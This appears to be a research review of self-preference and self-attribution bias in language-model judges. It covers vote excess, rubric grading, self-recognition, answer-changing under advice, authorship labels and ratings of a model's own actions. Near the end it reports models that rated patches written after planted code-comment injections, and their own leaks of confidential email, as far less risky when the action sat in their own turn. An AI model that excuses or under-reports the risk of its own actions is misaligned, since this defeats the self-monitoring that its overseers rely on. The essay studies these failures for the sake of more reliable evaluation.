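Suppose a judge and a rival answer the same 100 questions. Only the judge is right on 80 of them, and only the rival is right on the other 20. The judge then compares each pair of answers without names. On the 80 questions it got right, it picks its own answer 76 times. On the other 20, it can't tell which answer is correct, so it guesses and picks its own wrong answer 10 times. In total it picks its own answer 86 times, although that answer was correct only 80 times, and it prefers its own answer in half of the cases where it was wrong. It looks biased by both measures, even though it never favored an answer for being its own.

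Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, write the excess of votes as

bias = (1 − a) × h − a × (1 − l)

where a is the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one, h is how often it votes for itself when its answer is worse, and l is how often it does so when its answer is better. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.05, or 0.06, which is the six undeserved votes. All of the unearned credit is in h, and guessing alone can make h large.

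A judge's guesses may not split evenly. A judge that dropped a minus sign while solving a problem may drop it again while checking, and will then prefer any answer with the same mistake. It might choose its own wrong answer 17 times out of 20, close to the 86% that Chen and colleagues found, and choose another writer's answer with the same error just as often.

One way to control for this is to keep the question and the rival's answer but replace the judge's wrong answer with a third model's wrong answer. In the example, the judge would pick the third model's answer 10 times out of 20, as often as it picked its own, so the difference would be zero. If it favored its own text, it might pick its own answer 14 times and the third model's 10 times, a difference of 20 percentage points. Roytburg and colleagues computed this difference for 16 models, using average vote probabilities instead of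 counts. They used nine datasets from four earlier lines of work, including those of Chen and colleagues and Panickssery and colleagues. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference also appeared when the judge rated another model's inferior answer. In about half of the experiments, the remaining self-preference was no longer statistically significant.

The results for the summaries from 2024 changed the most. When GPT-4's own CNN/DailyMail summary was the worse of the two, GPT-4 gave it an average probability of 49%. It gave other models' inferior summaries about 67%, so it judged its own more harshly. The XSUM results were similar. These comparisons rest on only 59 and 104 inferior summaries, and GPT-5 decided which summaries were inferior, using a prompt that Roytburg and colleagues had tuned against a small set of human judgments. Even so, the results remove much of the reason to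 think that GPT-4 was unfairly favoring its own summaries in that experiment.

Other judges kept a clear preference. On MATH500, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model gave its own wrong answers a probability of 54%, 20 points more than it gave other models' wrong answers. On MMLU, a difference of 23 points remained for Llama 3.3 70B. The average of 89.6% therefore describes the earlier measurements as a group better than it describes any particular judge.

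Some of the 89.6% could also reflect familiarity rather than uncertainty. The subtraction removes anything a judge's wrong answers share with other models' wrong answers, including familiar wording. A judge that favors easily predicted text, whoever wrote it, would give the third model's answer much the same boost if the two answers were similar in style. Roytburg and colleagues matched the answers by whether they lost to the same rival, and in further checks by whether they gave the same wrong answer or came from similarly capable models, but not by perplexity.

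Their more direct evidence for uncertainty is the entropy of the votes, which is highest when the judge gives each answer a probability of 50% and zero when it is certain. A judge's entropy on hard questions was nearly the same whether it was rating itself or another model, with a correlation of 0.85. But entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge prefers. A judge that gives its own answer 70% in one comparison and a third model's answer 30% in another has the same entropy both times, so similar entropy does not show that it treats the two answers equally.

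The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges reason at length before the verdict. Chen and colleagues had found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they did this. With the third-model comparison, the benefit was inconsistent, and Qwen judges tended to show more self-preference after reasoning.

### Checklists and unit tests

*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, April 2026) studied judges that apply a checklist. The judge sees one text and one criterion at a time and marks whether the text meets it. On the coding benchmark LiveCodeBench, each criterion was a unit test, which a program either passes or fails when run. On IFEval, the criteria were instructions that a script can check, such as avoiding commas. HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, has more subjective criteria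 written by people, so the standard there was a majority vote of five judges.

Their measure is the rate at which a judge wrongly marks failed criteria as met in its own text, divided by the same rate for text from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means equal treatment. On LiveCodeBench, most of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 1.78, and Qwen 3 235B had 0.83. GPT-5 had 20.15, because it wrongly marked as passed 38% of the tests its own programs failed, but only about 2% of the tests that unrelated models' programs failed.

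GPT-5's rare mistakes could be subtler than other models'. To check this, Pombal and colleagues looked only at tests that both GPT-5's program and another model's program had failed. GPT-5 was still about 5.5 times as likely to wrongly pass its own program as Claude Sonnet 4.5's, though with 209 tests the true ratio could plausibly be anywhere from 3 to 13. This makes general difficulty an unlikely explanation. It doesn't rule out an explanation like the repeated minus sign, because two programs can fail the same test through different errors, and GPT-5 may find its own kind of error hardest to see. It could have that blind spot without preferring familiar wording or having any idea who wrote the program.

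Pombal and colleagues also tested familiarity and recognition directly, using the nine judges whose token probabilities were available, which excluded GPT-5 and the Claude models. For each judge, they sorted all the texts into quarters by perplexity and computed the ratio within each quarter. They also asked each judge whether it had written each text. For the texts it had in fact written, they computed the ratio separately for those where it answered yes and those where it answered no.

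| Benchmark | Own text in the lowest-perplexity quarter | Own text the judge claimed | Own text the judge disowned |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | 1.48 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | 1.03 | 1.01 | 0.78 |
| IFEval | 0.94 | 1.16 | 1.09 |

If familiarity were the whole explanation, the ratio should fall to about 1 among texts that are all easy to predict. In the quarter of texts with the lowest perplexity, it did on IFEval and nearly did on HealthBench, but on LiveCodeBench it was still 1.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.10 to 2.61. The higher quarters are of little use because they contain few of a judge's own texts. Familiarity could still contribute to the 1.48, since a judge's own programs may have the lowest perplexity even within the lowest quarter. Program length may matter too. Across all twelve judges, the LiveCodeBench ratio was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of a judge's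 own programs and 5.32 for the longest.

The split by recognition supports Panickssery and colleagues less than it first seems to. On LiveCodeBench, the judges were lenient toward their own programs when they claimed them and strict when they disowned them. A judge that merely fails to recognize its program should treat it like anyone else's, which would give a ratio of about 1. The ratio was 0.72, so the judges were harder on their disowned programs than on those of unrelated models. Perhaps they disowned these programs because the code looked bad.

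### Guessing authorship from quality

St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues examined this possibility in *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (August 2026). They collected replies to 250 prompts covering summaries, conversation, safety questions and code, and asked up to 21 models which replies were their own. They also asked which replies were better, using a nearly identical prompt.

When models compared two replies side by side, how often a model preferred its own replies accounted for 61% to 89% of the variation in how well it recognized them, depending on the type of task. Models identified their own replies almost perfectly when the other reply came from a much weaker model, but did worse than chance when it came from a stronger one. This pattern would be expected if models claim whichever reply looks better, because a model that recognized its own style should not do worse than chance against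 any other model.

St. Amand and colleagues conclude that this rule of thumb explains a good part of apparent self-recognition but not all of it. They measured the strength gap between two models by their Elo ratings, which summarize human votes in comparisons like those on Chatbot Arena. This gap explained 23% to 34% of the variation in accuracy. They also estimated each model's accuracy against an opponent of equal rating. With two replies side by side in the user turn, 21 of 23 models were above chance, 17 of them clearly. With a single reply in the assistant turn, accuracy was close to chance.

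Even the better-than-chance results don't show that recognition comes first. A judge might find its own reply slightly better because the wording is familiar, and then claim whichever reply looks better as its own. It would identify its own text more often than chance against an equally good opponent, and recognition would correlate with preference, but only because the preference caused the recognition. St. Amand and colleagues also did not control for the length or correctness of the replies, which can differ between equally rated models.

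St. Amand and colleagues tested the direction of cause more directly by training models to claim text as their own. After learning to claim their own text, two models ranked it higher as judges on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 instructions. GPT-OSS 20B moved its own replies up by 0.76 places on average and Qwen 3.0 30B by 0.45, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly moved its own down. The researchers then trained models to claim another model's text. GPT-OSS 20B learned to claim Qwen's replies and, as a judge, moved them up by 1.14 places. Qwen, trained to claim the replies of the larger GPT-OSS 120B, moved those up by 0.33.

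This improves on the 2024 fine-tuning test, because training that only made a judge more sensitive to style would not have shifted its preference toward the particular model it had learned to claim. The shift is also hard to explain by familiarity alone, unless learning to claim Qwen's replies somehow made them easier to predict. The older objection still partly applies, because GPT-OSS 20B had learned to pick replies with Qwen's features and may have kept picking them when asked to rank by quality. The largest effects came from training on pairs of replies in the user turn, the format closest to the judging task, as one would expect if the trained choice carried over.

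### Recognizing a style

Familiarity probably has a modest influence on many judges. It could account for the small remainder on HealthBench and some of what the third-model comparison subtracts, but it is a doubtful explanation for the judges that pass their own faulty programs, unless finer matching on perplexity removes the effect. Recognition may explain part of the rest, since some models do identify their own text when quality gives them little help, and teaching a model to claim a style as its own can change what it prefers. A judge's blind spot for its own errors is a competing explanation for both, and none of these experiments isolates it.

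A model could reliably recognize its own text without having a self-model. A short program could measure a text's perplexity under GPT-2 and print "GPT-2 wrote this" whenever the perplexity is low. It could be fairly accurate, and it would work just as well if GPT-2 itself did the calculation, but nothing in it would represent GPT-2 as the one judging. In 2024, Panickssery and colleagues specified that they used "self" only in a "prosaic" sense, for text that came from the same model.

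Authorship inference and motivated defense both require the judge's self-model to affect the rating. In both explanations, the style leads the judge to conclude that it wrote the text, and that conclusion raises the rating. Alternatively, the style might raise the rating directly and separately prompt the claim of authorship, so the judge would rate the text just as highly if the question of who wrote it never came up. Recognition and preference would occur together either way, so measuring them together cannot show whether the self-model affects the rating as long as style is the judge's only evidence of authorship.

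One way to separate the two explanations is to change what the judge believes about the author while leaving the text alone. Panickssery and colleagues tried this in a small way by labeling each summary with its source and then swapping the labels. On XSUM, GPT-4's preference for its own summary fell from 0.73 with the correct names to 0.32 with the swapped ones, so it mostly followed the label. On CNN/DailyMail it fell only from 0.94 to 0.89, and Llama 2's preference hardly changed on either dataset. GPT-4 may also have favored its own name because it belongs to a strong model, and another judge might do the same. The summaries also differed in their writing, which evidently mattered more than the names on CNN/DailyMail. A cleaner test would remove differences in style, for instance by using answers that are only a letter or a number, which look the same whoever gives them.

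## Showing, hiding and relabeling an earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (2025), Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues used single-letter answers to test whether a model sticks to its first choice because it can see that choice. A journal version appeared in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2026. Most of the experiments used Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight Google model with 12 billion parameters.

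### The same question with and without the first answer

For each question, Gemma chose between two latitudes for a city, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. It got about three quarters right. Kumaran and colleagues then opened a new context containing the question, the model's first reply and a second message from the user. In half of the runs, the reply appeared unchanged, for instance "My answer is b". In the other half, "xx" replaced the letter. Hiding the letter left the model with no record of its choice, which experimenters can't do to a person's memory.

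The user's second message included advice from a made-up language model. The advice agreed with the first answer, opposed it, or was replaced by "xx". The made-up model's stated accuracy ranged from 50%, which is chance with two options, to 100%. Gemma answered each of 2,000 questions in all 36 combinations of these conditions.

Kumaran and colleagues measured the model's confidence from its logits, the raw scores that the softmax formula turns into token probabilities, rather than asking the model how confident it was. They compared the logits for "a" and "b" at the point where the letter was due. Gemma's raw probabilities were too extreme, so they first divided the logits by 3.3, the value that made confidence match accuracy as closely as possible on separate questions. If the logit for "b" is 3.3 higher than the logit for "a", the probability of "b" is 0.96 before the division and 0.73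 after it. They measured confidence in the first choice again in the new context, even when the model had switched to the other option.

Gemma changed its first answer in 32.5% of runs when that answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible, averaged over all kinds of advice. When the advice opposed the answer, Gemma changed it in 85.0% of runs with the answer hidden and 39.2% with it visible. Gemma never changed a visible answer when the advice was hidden or agreed with it. Seeing the answer also raised Gemma's confidence in it by 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1.

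Other models also changed their answers more often when their first answer was hidden. OpenAI's o1-preview, which reasons before it answers, did so in 42.6% of runs with the first answer hidden and 18.1% with it visible. The difference was 16.7 percentage points for a larger Gemma 3 model and 15.3 for GPT-4o. An earlier study, *LLM Agents Can Be Choice-Supportive Biased Evaluators*, adapted tasks from human psychology for 19 models and also found evaluations that favored a model's initial choice, a tendency psychologists call choice-supportive bias.

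### What an earlier answer is worth

To decide how much of this is a mistake, Kumaran and colleagues compared Gemma with an ideal observer that updates its confidence by Bayes' rule. Suppose the model is 70% confident in option b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time recommends a. If b is correct, the adviser has made a mistake, which has a probability of 0.3. If a is correct, the adviser has got it right, which has a probability of 0.7. The model's confidence in b should then be

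P(b is correct, given the advice) = (0.7 × 0.3) / (0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7) = 0.21 / 0.42 = 0.5

The advice exactly offsets the model's initial evidence, so the model should be undecided. More generally, an ideal observer switches answers when its confidence in its first answer is lower than the adviser's accuracy.

The model's confidence should not change when it sees its own first answer. That answer came from the same knowledge that produced the 70%, so it is not additional evidence.

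Seeing its first answer can't justify a general rise in Gemma's confidence, even if that answer preserves something the model missed on its second look at the question. The two looks may differ slightly, and Gemma did change its answer in roughly 12% of runs when both the answer and the advice were hidden. But its first answers were right about three quarters of the time, so its average confidence in them should stay near 0.75 whatever it learns from seeing them. Without advice, its average confidence was within 0.001 of the ideal when the answer was hidden and 0.21 too high when the answer was visible.

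But Gemma gave opposing advice too much weight when its first answer was hidden. Its confidence in that answer fell on average 2.58 times as far as Bayes' rule would warrant. In the example above, a fall of that size would take it from 0.7 to about 0.18 instead of 0.5. When the adviser was 70% accurate, Gemma usually switched unless its initial confidence was above 0.96, although it should have stayed with any confidence above 0.7. When the adviser was no better than a coin toss, Gemma still usually switched if its confidence was below 0.77. Supporting advice moved its confidence by only about 10% more than it should have.

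A model motivated to defend its answer should discount objections and welcome support. Gemma overreacted to objections even when it could see its answer. After Kumaran and colleagues subtracted the boost from seeing the answer, opposing advice still had twice the effect it should have had. With no advice, GPT-4o changed its answer in 35.2% of runs when the answer was hidden and 0.7% when it was visible, but with opposing advice the rates were 87.9% and 83.8%. Seeing its answer thus made little difference when advice opposed it, which is when a motive to defend the answer should matter most. Still, training that rewards agreement with users could have given these models a strong tendency to defer, which would make a weaker motive to defend their answers hard to detect.

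### Copying, context and authorship

Kumaran and colleagues ran three further experiments to find out why the visible answer mattered. To test whether the model simply copied the letter without considering the question again, they gave it an easier task, picking the even number out of two, and in some runs replaced its correct answer with the wrong one. Averaged over all kinds of advice, the model rejected the wrong answer in 74.5% of runs but changed its own correct answer in only 8.8%, so it must have considered the question again.

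This rules out blind copying, but seeing an answer could still make the model more likely to choose it. Suppose that seeing an answer multiplies its odds by seven. An answer with a probability of 0.7 would rise to 0.94, so the model would seldom abandon it. An obviously wrong answer with a probability of 0.001 would rise only to 0.007, so the model would still reject it. The same effect could therefore explain both results, because the wrong answers were obviously wrong and the latitudes were harder to judge.

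Another possibility was that the model relies more on text in its context, such as the visible answer, than on knowledge stored in its weights, such as the latitude of a real city. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues invented 400 cities with four-letter names and listed their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the context. The model still changed its answer less often when the answer was visible (17.2% of runs) than when it was hidden (33.2%). Most of the effect from the original experiment therefore remained. The main text reports no significant difference in its size, but a figure caption in the supplement calls it significantly smaller.

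In the last experiment, Kumaran and colleagues told the model that the visible answer had come from a different language model, and the effect disappeared. The model changed the answer in 33.2% of runs when it was visible and 31.3% when it was hidden, a difference that was not statistically significant. The researchers took the effect's dependence on the answer's source as evidence for a drive for self-consistency.

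This result is a serious problem for the narrow conditioning account, in which authorship makes no difference. The supplement lists changes only to the user's second message, so the letter apparently stayed in the assistant turn. If so, the same letter in the same place lost its influence once the user attributed it to someone else. But the supplement reports this test for only one model, and the user's message changed in more than the author's name.

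### Consistency or a judgment of the source

The new message attributed the visible answer to "LLM 1", a model of similar size to the one answering, and added that LLM 1's accuracy was unknown. It called the adviser "LLM 2" and stated its accuracy as before. The original message had called the visible answer the model's own, without giving an accuracy. The model might therefore have ignored LLM 1's answer because the prompt gave it no reason to trust that answer.

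A calculation shows how this could produce both results without any drive for consistency. Suppose a model with 70% confidence in b treats its own visible answer as independent advice from a source that is right 75% of the time. Its confidence would rise to

(0.7 × 0.75) / (0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0.25) = 0.525 / 0.6 = 0.875

The rise of 0.175 is close to Gemma's average rise of 0.21. If the model instead treats a source of unknown accuracy as no better than chance, its confidence stays at 0.7. Gemma may therefore have counted the same evidence twice because it overestimated how informative its answer was. This would still be authorship inference, but with an error, and Kumaran and colleagues suggest that visible answers may serve as "proxies for the underlying evidence that generated them".

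But Gemma would have had to weigh its sources rather badly. Another model of similar size would probably be about as accurate as Gemma, and its answer, unlike Gemma's own, would be new evidence. Because the answer attributed to LLM 1 was really Gemma's first choice, it would usually match the answer Gemma was already likely to give. That agreement should have made Gemma less likely to switch. Instead, Gemma gave weight to its own answer, which added no new evidence, and none to an answer that seemed to come from an independent source.

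Stating the same accuracy for both sources would help to separate these explanations. The user could say that the visible answer came from a source with 75% accuracy, and call that source Gemma in some runs and LLM 1 in others. A difference in reliability could then no longer explain a difference in the results. If the model still held on only to its own answer, that would suggest something closer to a drive for consistency, though that drive might itself be a habit learned from human writing.

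### Answers the model never chose

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* that a model's tendency to favor an answer attributed to it doesn't depend on its having chosen that answer. It should depend on that if the model holds on to an answer because it once had reason to choose it. They placed an answer to a multiple-choice question from MMLU in either the assistant turn or the user turn, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They did this for all four options, so the model would not have chosen at least three of the four answers placed in the assistant turn.

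Across six models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, confidence was higher for answers in the assistant turn than for answers in the user turn. The average difference was 18 percentage points when the models gave a percentage and 27 points when they chose from a scale of words such as "low" and "very high". In GPT-5.2, the differences were 11 and 22 points. Only one of the four options could be correct, so confidence in them should have added up to 100%. The average total was between 135% and 243% for answers in the user turn, depending on how the researchers asked, and between 198% and 315% for answers in the assistant turn.

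Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model trusts its own process because it assumes it would have given a different answer if it had not been confident in this one. This authorship inference is wrong here because the researchers supplied the answers. However, the two prompts for percentages differed in wording as well as position. One referred to confidence that "your answer" was correct, and the other to confidence that "the answer" was correct. The model could have responded to the word "your", to the turn, or to both.

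Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, found that this one word can matter a lot. They gave eight models 78 moral dilemmas and recorded each model's preferred position on a scale from 1 to 7. They then repeated each dilemma and falsely told the model that a different position had been its own previous answer, the user's or another AI's. They counted how often the model then gave this planted position a higher probability than its original one. For GPT-4o, this happened in 91% of cases when the position was supposedly its own, 44% when it was the user's and 17% when it was another AI's.

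The self-label read "Note that your previous answer was", so Wang and Koch tested "Note that" and "your" separately on 20 of the dilemmas. GPT-4o adopted the planted position in 81% of cases with both, 24% with "your" alone, 13% with "Note that" alone and 11% with neither. For Qwen-3.7-Max, "your" alone raised the rate from 10% to 36%. The wording made little difference to GPT-5.4. In the full experiment, the gap in adoption rates between answers labeled as the model's own and those labeled as another AI's was 74 points for GPT-4o and 5 for GPT-5.4. The gap was smaller in all five newer models than in the three older ones.

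For a moral dilemma, believing such a label can be reasonable, because the model's own previous answer would be good evidence of what it thinks and another AI's would not. If the model were also protecting its supposed answer, it should defend that answer more strongly than one it had adopted from someone else. Wang and Koch tested this by giving the model an argument for the position it had originally preferred. The label had affected which positions the model adopted, but GPT-4o kept the planted positions it had adopted about 24% of the time whether the label named the model, the user or another AI.

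This counts against motivated defense, though the comparison is imperfect. GPT-4o seldom accepted a position from another AI, and the few it did accept may already have been plausible to it. Those positions should be easier to keep, which could hide some extra tendency to keep positions labeled as its own. Comparing the same dilemmas and planted positions under all three labels would remove part of this problem.

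Telling a model that an argument is its own can also make it more likely to abandon its current answer. In *Who Flips?*, Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) first instructed models to argue for wrong options on MMLU questions. In a new session, a model answered the question correctly and then saw its earlier argument for a wrong option. The prompt either named no author or stated that the model had produced this reasoning in an earlier session when asked the same question. Attributing the argument to the model made all seven models give up the correct answer more often, by 7.1 percentage points on average. The rate rose from 64.3% to 83.0% for Qwen3.5-4B, but by less than a percentage point for the larger Gemma 4 26B.

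A model motivated to protect the answer it had just given should have resisted this. It could instead have been protecting its supposed earlier reasoning, but then the self-defense explanation makes no prediction until someone specifies which output the model is defending. Authorship inference makes a more specific prediction. If the model believes it reached a different answer in another session, it has learned that its judgment on this question is unstable, and lower confidence is reasonable. The model had no way to know that Nikeghbal and colleagues had told it to argue for the wrong option.

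### Choices without a writing style

These experiments test whether a model keeps an answer, and *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* applies the same idea to scores. In this August 2026 study from the Korean university KAIST, Chae, Kim and colleagues wanted models to judge one another's work without seeing one another's prose. They gave ten models a pool of 200 ready-made sentences, each describing an event, a character, a setting or a style for a story. Each model chose the 20 sentences it judged most useful for a single story, which was never written, and did this 30 times.

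All the models chose from the same sentences, so their selections differed in content but not in wording. A simple program that compared each selection with the most similar others still identified the model that made it 50.7% of the time, against 10% by chance. The judges might therefore have been able to recognize their own selections, but Chae and colleagues did not test this.

In the first experiment, every judge rated all 300 selections without knowing who had made them. They scored each from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, how far the elements depended on one another (dimensionality) and whether the story would be worth telling (tellability). Seven of the ten judges rated their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 rated its own 1.09 points higher and GPT-5.5 0.86 higher, while Grok 4.3 and a small Qwen3.6 model rated theirs 0.67 and 0.90 lower.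 But other judges also liked Kimi's and GPT-5.5's selections, so much of the difference could reflect quality.

Chae and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effect of judging one's own work from the quality of each model's selections and the strictness of each judge. With all ten judges included, a judge's own selections gained 0.181 points. But two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, gave nearly the same scores to everything. Such a judge can seem to favor its own selections simply because it doesn't mark them down when other judges do. Without these two judges, the advantage fell to 0.003 points.

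When Chae and colleagues kept all ten judges but let each differ in how much it favored its own work, the average preference was still 0.181, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes both zero and a moderate preference. The judges varied considerably, with a standard deviation of 0.41 points, so some may have favored their own selections while others marked theirs down.

In the second experiment, the prompt labeled each selection as either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". It named no model, so that a model's reputation would not affect the ratings. For each judge, Chae and colleagues paired the judge's own selections with other models' selections that it had rated about equally in the first experiment. They then showed the judge every selection under both labels.

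| True source | Labeled as the judge's own | Labeled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge itself | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The table gives average scores on the seven-point scale. The label changed the average by about 0.43 points. The self-label raised scores on every criterion, by 0.29 points for coherence, 0.32 for tellability, 0.53 for originality and 0.57 for dimensionality. The true source made almost no difference, which was bound to happen because the researchers had matched the selections by score. But the label had the same effect on a judge's own selections as on anyone else's, so its effect didn't depend on actual authorship.

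Comparing these scores with those from the first experiment shows which label changed them. Six judges raised their scores for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as another model's. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores by 0.28 points under the self-label and hardly changed them under the other label. GPT-5.5 lowered its scores by 0.34 points under the other-model label and left them unchanged under the self-label. Comparing only the two labels would have shown a similar bias in both judges and hidden this difference.

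### What the labels leave undecided

Neither familiarity nor narrow conditioning can explain these label effects, because the sentences were the same under both labels. The scores without labels also give little support to familiarity. Each judge should have found its own combinations of sentences somewhat more predictable, but on average the judges showed no clear preference for them. This was a weak test, though, because the familiarity explanation is mainly about wording, and the wording was equally familiar whoever had chosen it. Khullar and colleagues, however, found that labels had little effect on ratings of code.

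Authorship inference and motivated defense both predict higher scores under a self-label, provided that the judge expects its own work to be good. The small Qwen3.6 model rated its own selections 0.90 points below the others when it wasn't told whose they were. It also showed the largest label effect of the ten models, scoring selections 0.65 points higher when told they were its own. If the label prompted the model to estimate its own ability, that estimate contradicted its unlabeled ratings. But the model had no access to those ratings and may simply have assumed it was good at the task, which wouldn't require a motive to defend its work.

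A smaller follow-up makes it less likely that a general wish to look good explains the bias. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and a model that was not among the judges rewrote them in a uniform style. Judges then rated pairs of similar quality on a scale from 1 to 10, again with both labels. The self-label raised novelty scores by 0.24 points and overall scores by 0.20, but lowered feasibility scores by 0.12. A judge defending its own proposal has no obvious reason to call it less feasible. It might do so if it sees novelty and feasibility as a trade-off, so that a proposal that seems more original also seems harder to carry out.

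Motivated defense could still explain a judge's criticism of its own work if the judge concedes a minor fault to make its praise more convincing. A better test would change what the judge believes about its own ability. Experimenters could tell the judge that human readers had ranked its earlier selections near the bottom, and in other runs tell it the same about the other model. If a self-label works as information, it should then lower scores, as a bad reputation would for any other model. A judge with a motive to protect its work should resist the bad news more when it concerns itself than when it concerns the other model. Neither Kumaran and colleagues nor Chae and colleagues varied the model's reputation in this way, so their results show that attribution matters but don't settle why.

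## Rating an action the model has just taken

Labels strongly affected how some models judged moral positions and story material. For code, Khullar and colleagues found that telling a model who wrote a patch had little effect on the patch's rating, but moving the patch elsewhere in the conversation could change the rating a lot. Their experiment most closely matches the opening example, in which the patch was rated 9 in one conversation and 3 in another.

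### One patch in three positions

Khullar and colleagues used bug reports from SWE-bench, a collection of real software issues with tests that show whether a patch resolves them. They chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that plausible but faulty patches would be common. Each model received a bug report with the relevant files and wrote a patch, which was checked with the tests. The model rated the patch's correctness in a new conversation (the baseline format), in a later turn of the same conversation (previous-turn), and in the same reply as the patch (same-turn).

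The researchers also tested how models judge risk. They planted comments in the code that looked like notes from a maintainer and asked for something unsafe, such as a database query that an attacker could exploit. When a model followed the planted instruction, it rated the patch's security risk and decided whether to approve it. In another task, a model handling a company's email could leak confidential documents, and the researchers compared its ratings of the leak's risk. They tested ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

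### Higher ratings for bad patches

Ratings are useful to a programmer if they separate patches that pass the tests from patches that fail. The study measures this with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen passing patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen failing one, counting ties as half. A perfect judge scores 1, and a judge that guesses scores 0.5. The AUROC was 0.99 at baseline, 0.92 in the previous-turn format and 0.89 in the same-turn format, where the judge rates a patch in the reply that produced it. The judge therefore ranked about 1 pair in 100 wrongly at baseline and about 11 in 100 in the same-turn format.

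Khullar and colleagues describe the comparison behind these numbers in three ways. In one passage, 0.99 is the baseline score for a model's own patches, while in another it is the score Claude Sonnet 4 achieved when judging patches from elsewhere. According to a figure caption, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 both rated GPT-5's patches. The account above follows the first description, in which only the format changes. If the caption is right, the judge changed too, and part of the drop could be because GPT-5 is worse than Claude Sonnet 4 at finding faults in GPT-5's code.

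The 0.99 is also surprisingly high for a judge that only reads the code. In the LessWrong discussion of *Self-Attribution Bias*, one reader noticed that nearly all the judges seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of GPT-5-nano, a much smaller model. That ranking would be odd if the ratings tracked correctness so closely across the whole study.

The AUROC fell because ratings rose more for failing patches, where a warning matters most, than for passing ones. If every rating had risen by two points, the patches' order and the AUROC would have stayed the same. Part of the difference may come from the scale, since a patch rated 3 can gain seven points but a patch already rated 9 can gain only one.

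Some effects on decisions were large. In one setting, a model was five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a planted instruction when the format implied the model had written the patch itself. In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated a leak 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk at baseline, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. The opposite change, from a low rating to a high one, was 5 to 10 times less common. That ratio may overstate the asymmetry, because a real leak usually gets a high rating at baseline, which leaves little room for the rating to rise.

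More reasoning did not reliably reduce the bias. Khullar and colleagues varied how much hidden reasoning Claude Sonnet 4 could do before it rated the risk of code, and found no consistent change in its leniency. Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort did not reduce self-preference on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a script can check. In some cases, though, leniency weakened as the reasoning grew longer. Khullar and colleagues suggest that long reasoning makes the interaction more off-policy, because the later context no longer contains all the text that led to the action.

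### Why a label does so little

Khullar and colleagues kept insecure patches in the baseline format and changed only whether the prompt attributed them to the model itself, to another model or to nobody. Each model's average risk ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points on a 10-point scale across these prompts. Placing the patch in the model's own turn lowered the risk rating by much more.

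Two other tests of labels had similar results. *The Quiet Bundling* describes one in which two coding agents graded 25 short Python programs labeled with randomly assigned authors. Neither agent gave meaningfully higher grades to code attributed to its own company. In the other test, Anthropic had Claude models grade the safety of an agent's behavior, and told them that either Claude or another developer's model had produced it. According to the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on that model's testing, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favored transcripts attributed to Claude by less than 0.2 points out of 10. The smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 showed more favoritism, especially when the prompt reminded it that it was Claude.

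Anthropic used transcripts from a model that was not among the graders, so that no grader could recognize its own work. This isolates the effect of the label, but the test would miss any leniency that appears only when a model rates work it actually produced.

Labeling a patch as the model's own has only a weak effect, which is hard to explain with either authorship inference or motivated defense. If a model is lenient because it believes it wrote the patch, telling it so should produce some of the same leniency. The model may not believe the label, or it may think its own patches are no more reliable than anyone else's. If the latter is true, authorship inference cannot explain the leniency in the other formats either.

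### The model's own patches and other models' patches

Khullar and colleagues also placed other models' patches in the assistant turn, to separate the effect of a patch's position from the effect of who wrote it. For most pairs of models, ratings rose much less for these patches than for patches the judge had written, and often they did not rise at all.

This excludes one simple explanation for the coding results, which is that a follow-up question such as "Now rate the correctness of the above patch" leads to higher ratings than a request to assess a proposed patch. If the format were the cause, it would have raised the ratings of everyone's patches by about the same amount. The result also contradicts the narrow conditioning account, in which any text in the model's turn should have the same influence, whoever wrote it.

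Outside coding, placing an action in the model's own turn was sometimes enough to lower its risk rating substantially. An earlier version of the study, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), included 65 high-risk situations on a computer, such as an email with a phishing link. The researchers first asked the model how risky the action would be, then put the action in the model's turn and asked again. The average rating fell from 82 to 61 on a 100-point scale, although the model had not chosen to act. Perhaps a click contains too little information for the model to tell that it came from elsewhere, whereas a patch reflects many choices that another model would have made differently.

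The results for essays are harder to interpret. Khullar and colleagues report that lenient shifts were more common than harsh ones, but their ranking of models by average shift shows seven of the ten as harsher toward essays presented as their own. The models had not written these essays in the conversation either.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026), in *The Self-Correction Illusion*, varied where a false claim appeared. They planted a claim such as 5 × 16 = 96 in an agent's own reasoning and asked the agent to check its work. In other runs, they repeated the claim verbatim in a user message, a tool's output or a memory entry. This raised the rate at which agents explicitly rejected it by 23 to 93 percentage points in 10 of 12 combinations of model and task. Llama 3.3 70B never rejected the false arithmetic in its own reasoning, but rejected it in 60% of cases when a user message repeated it.

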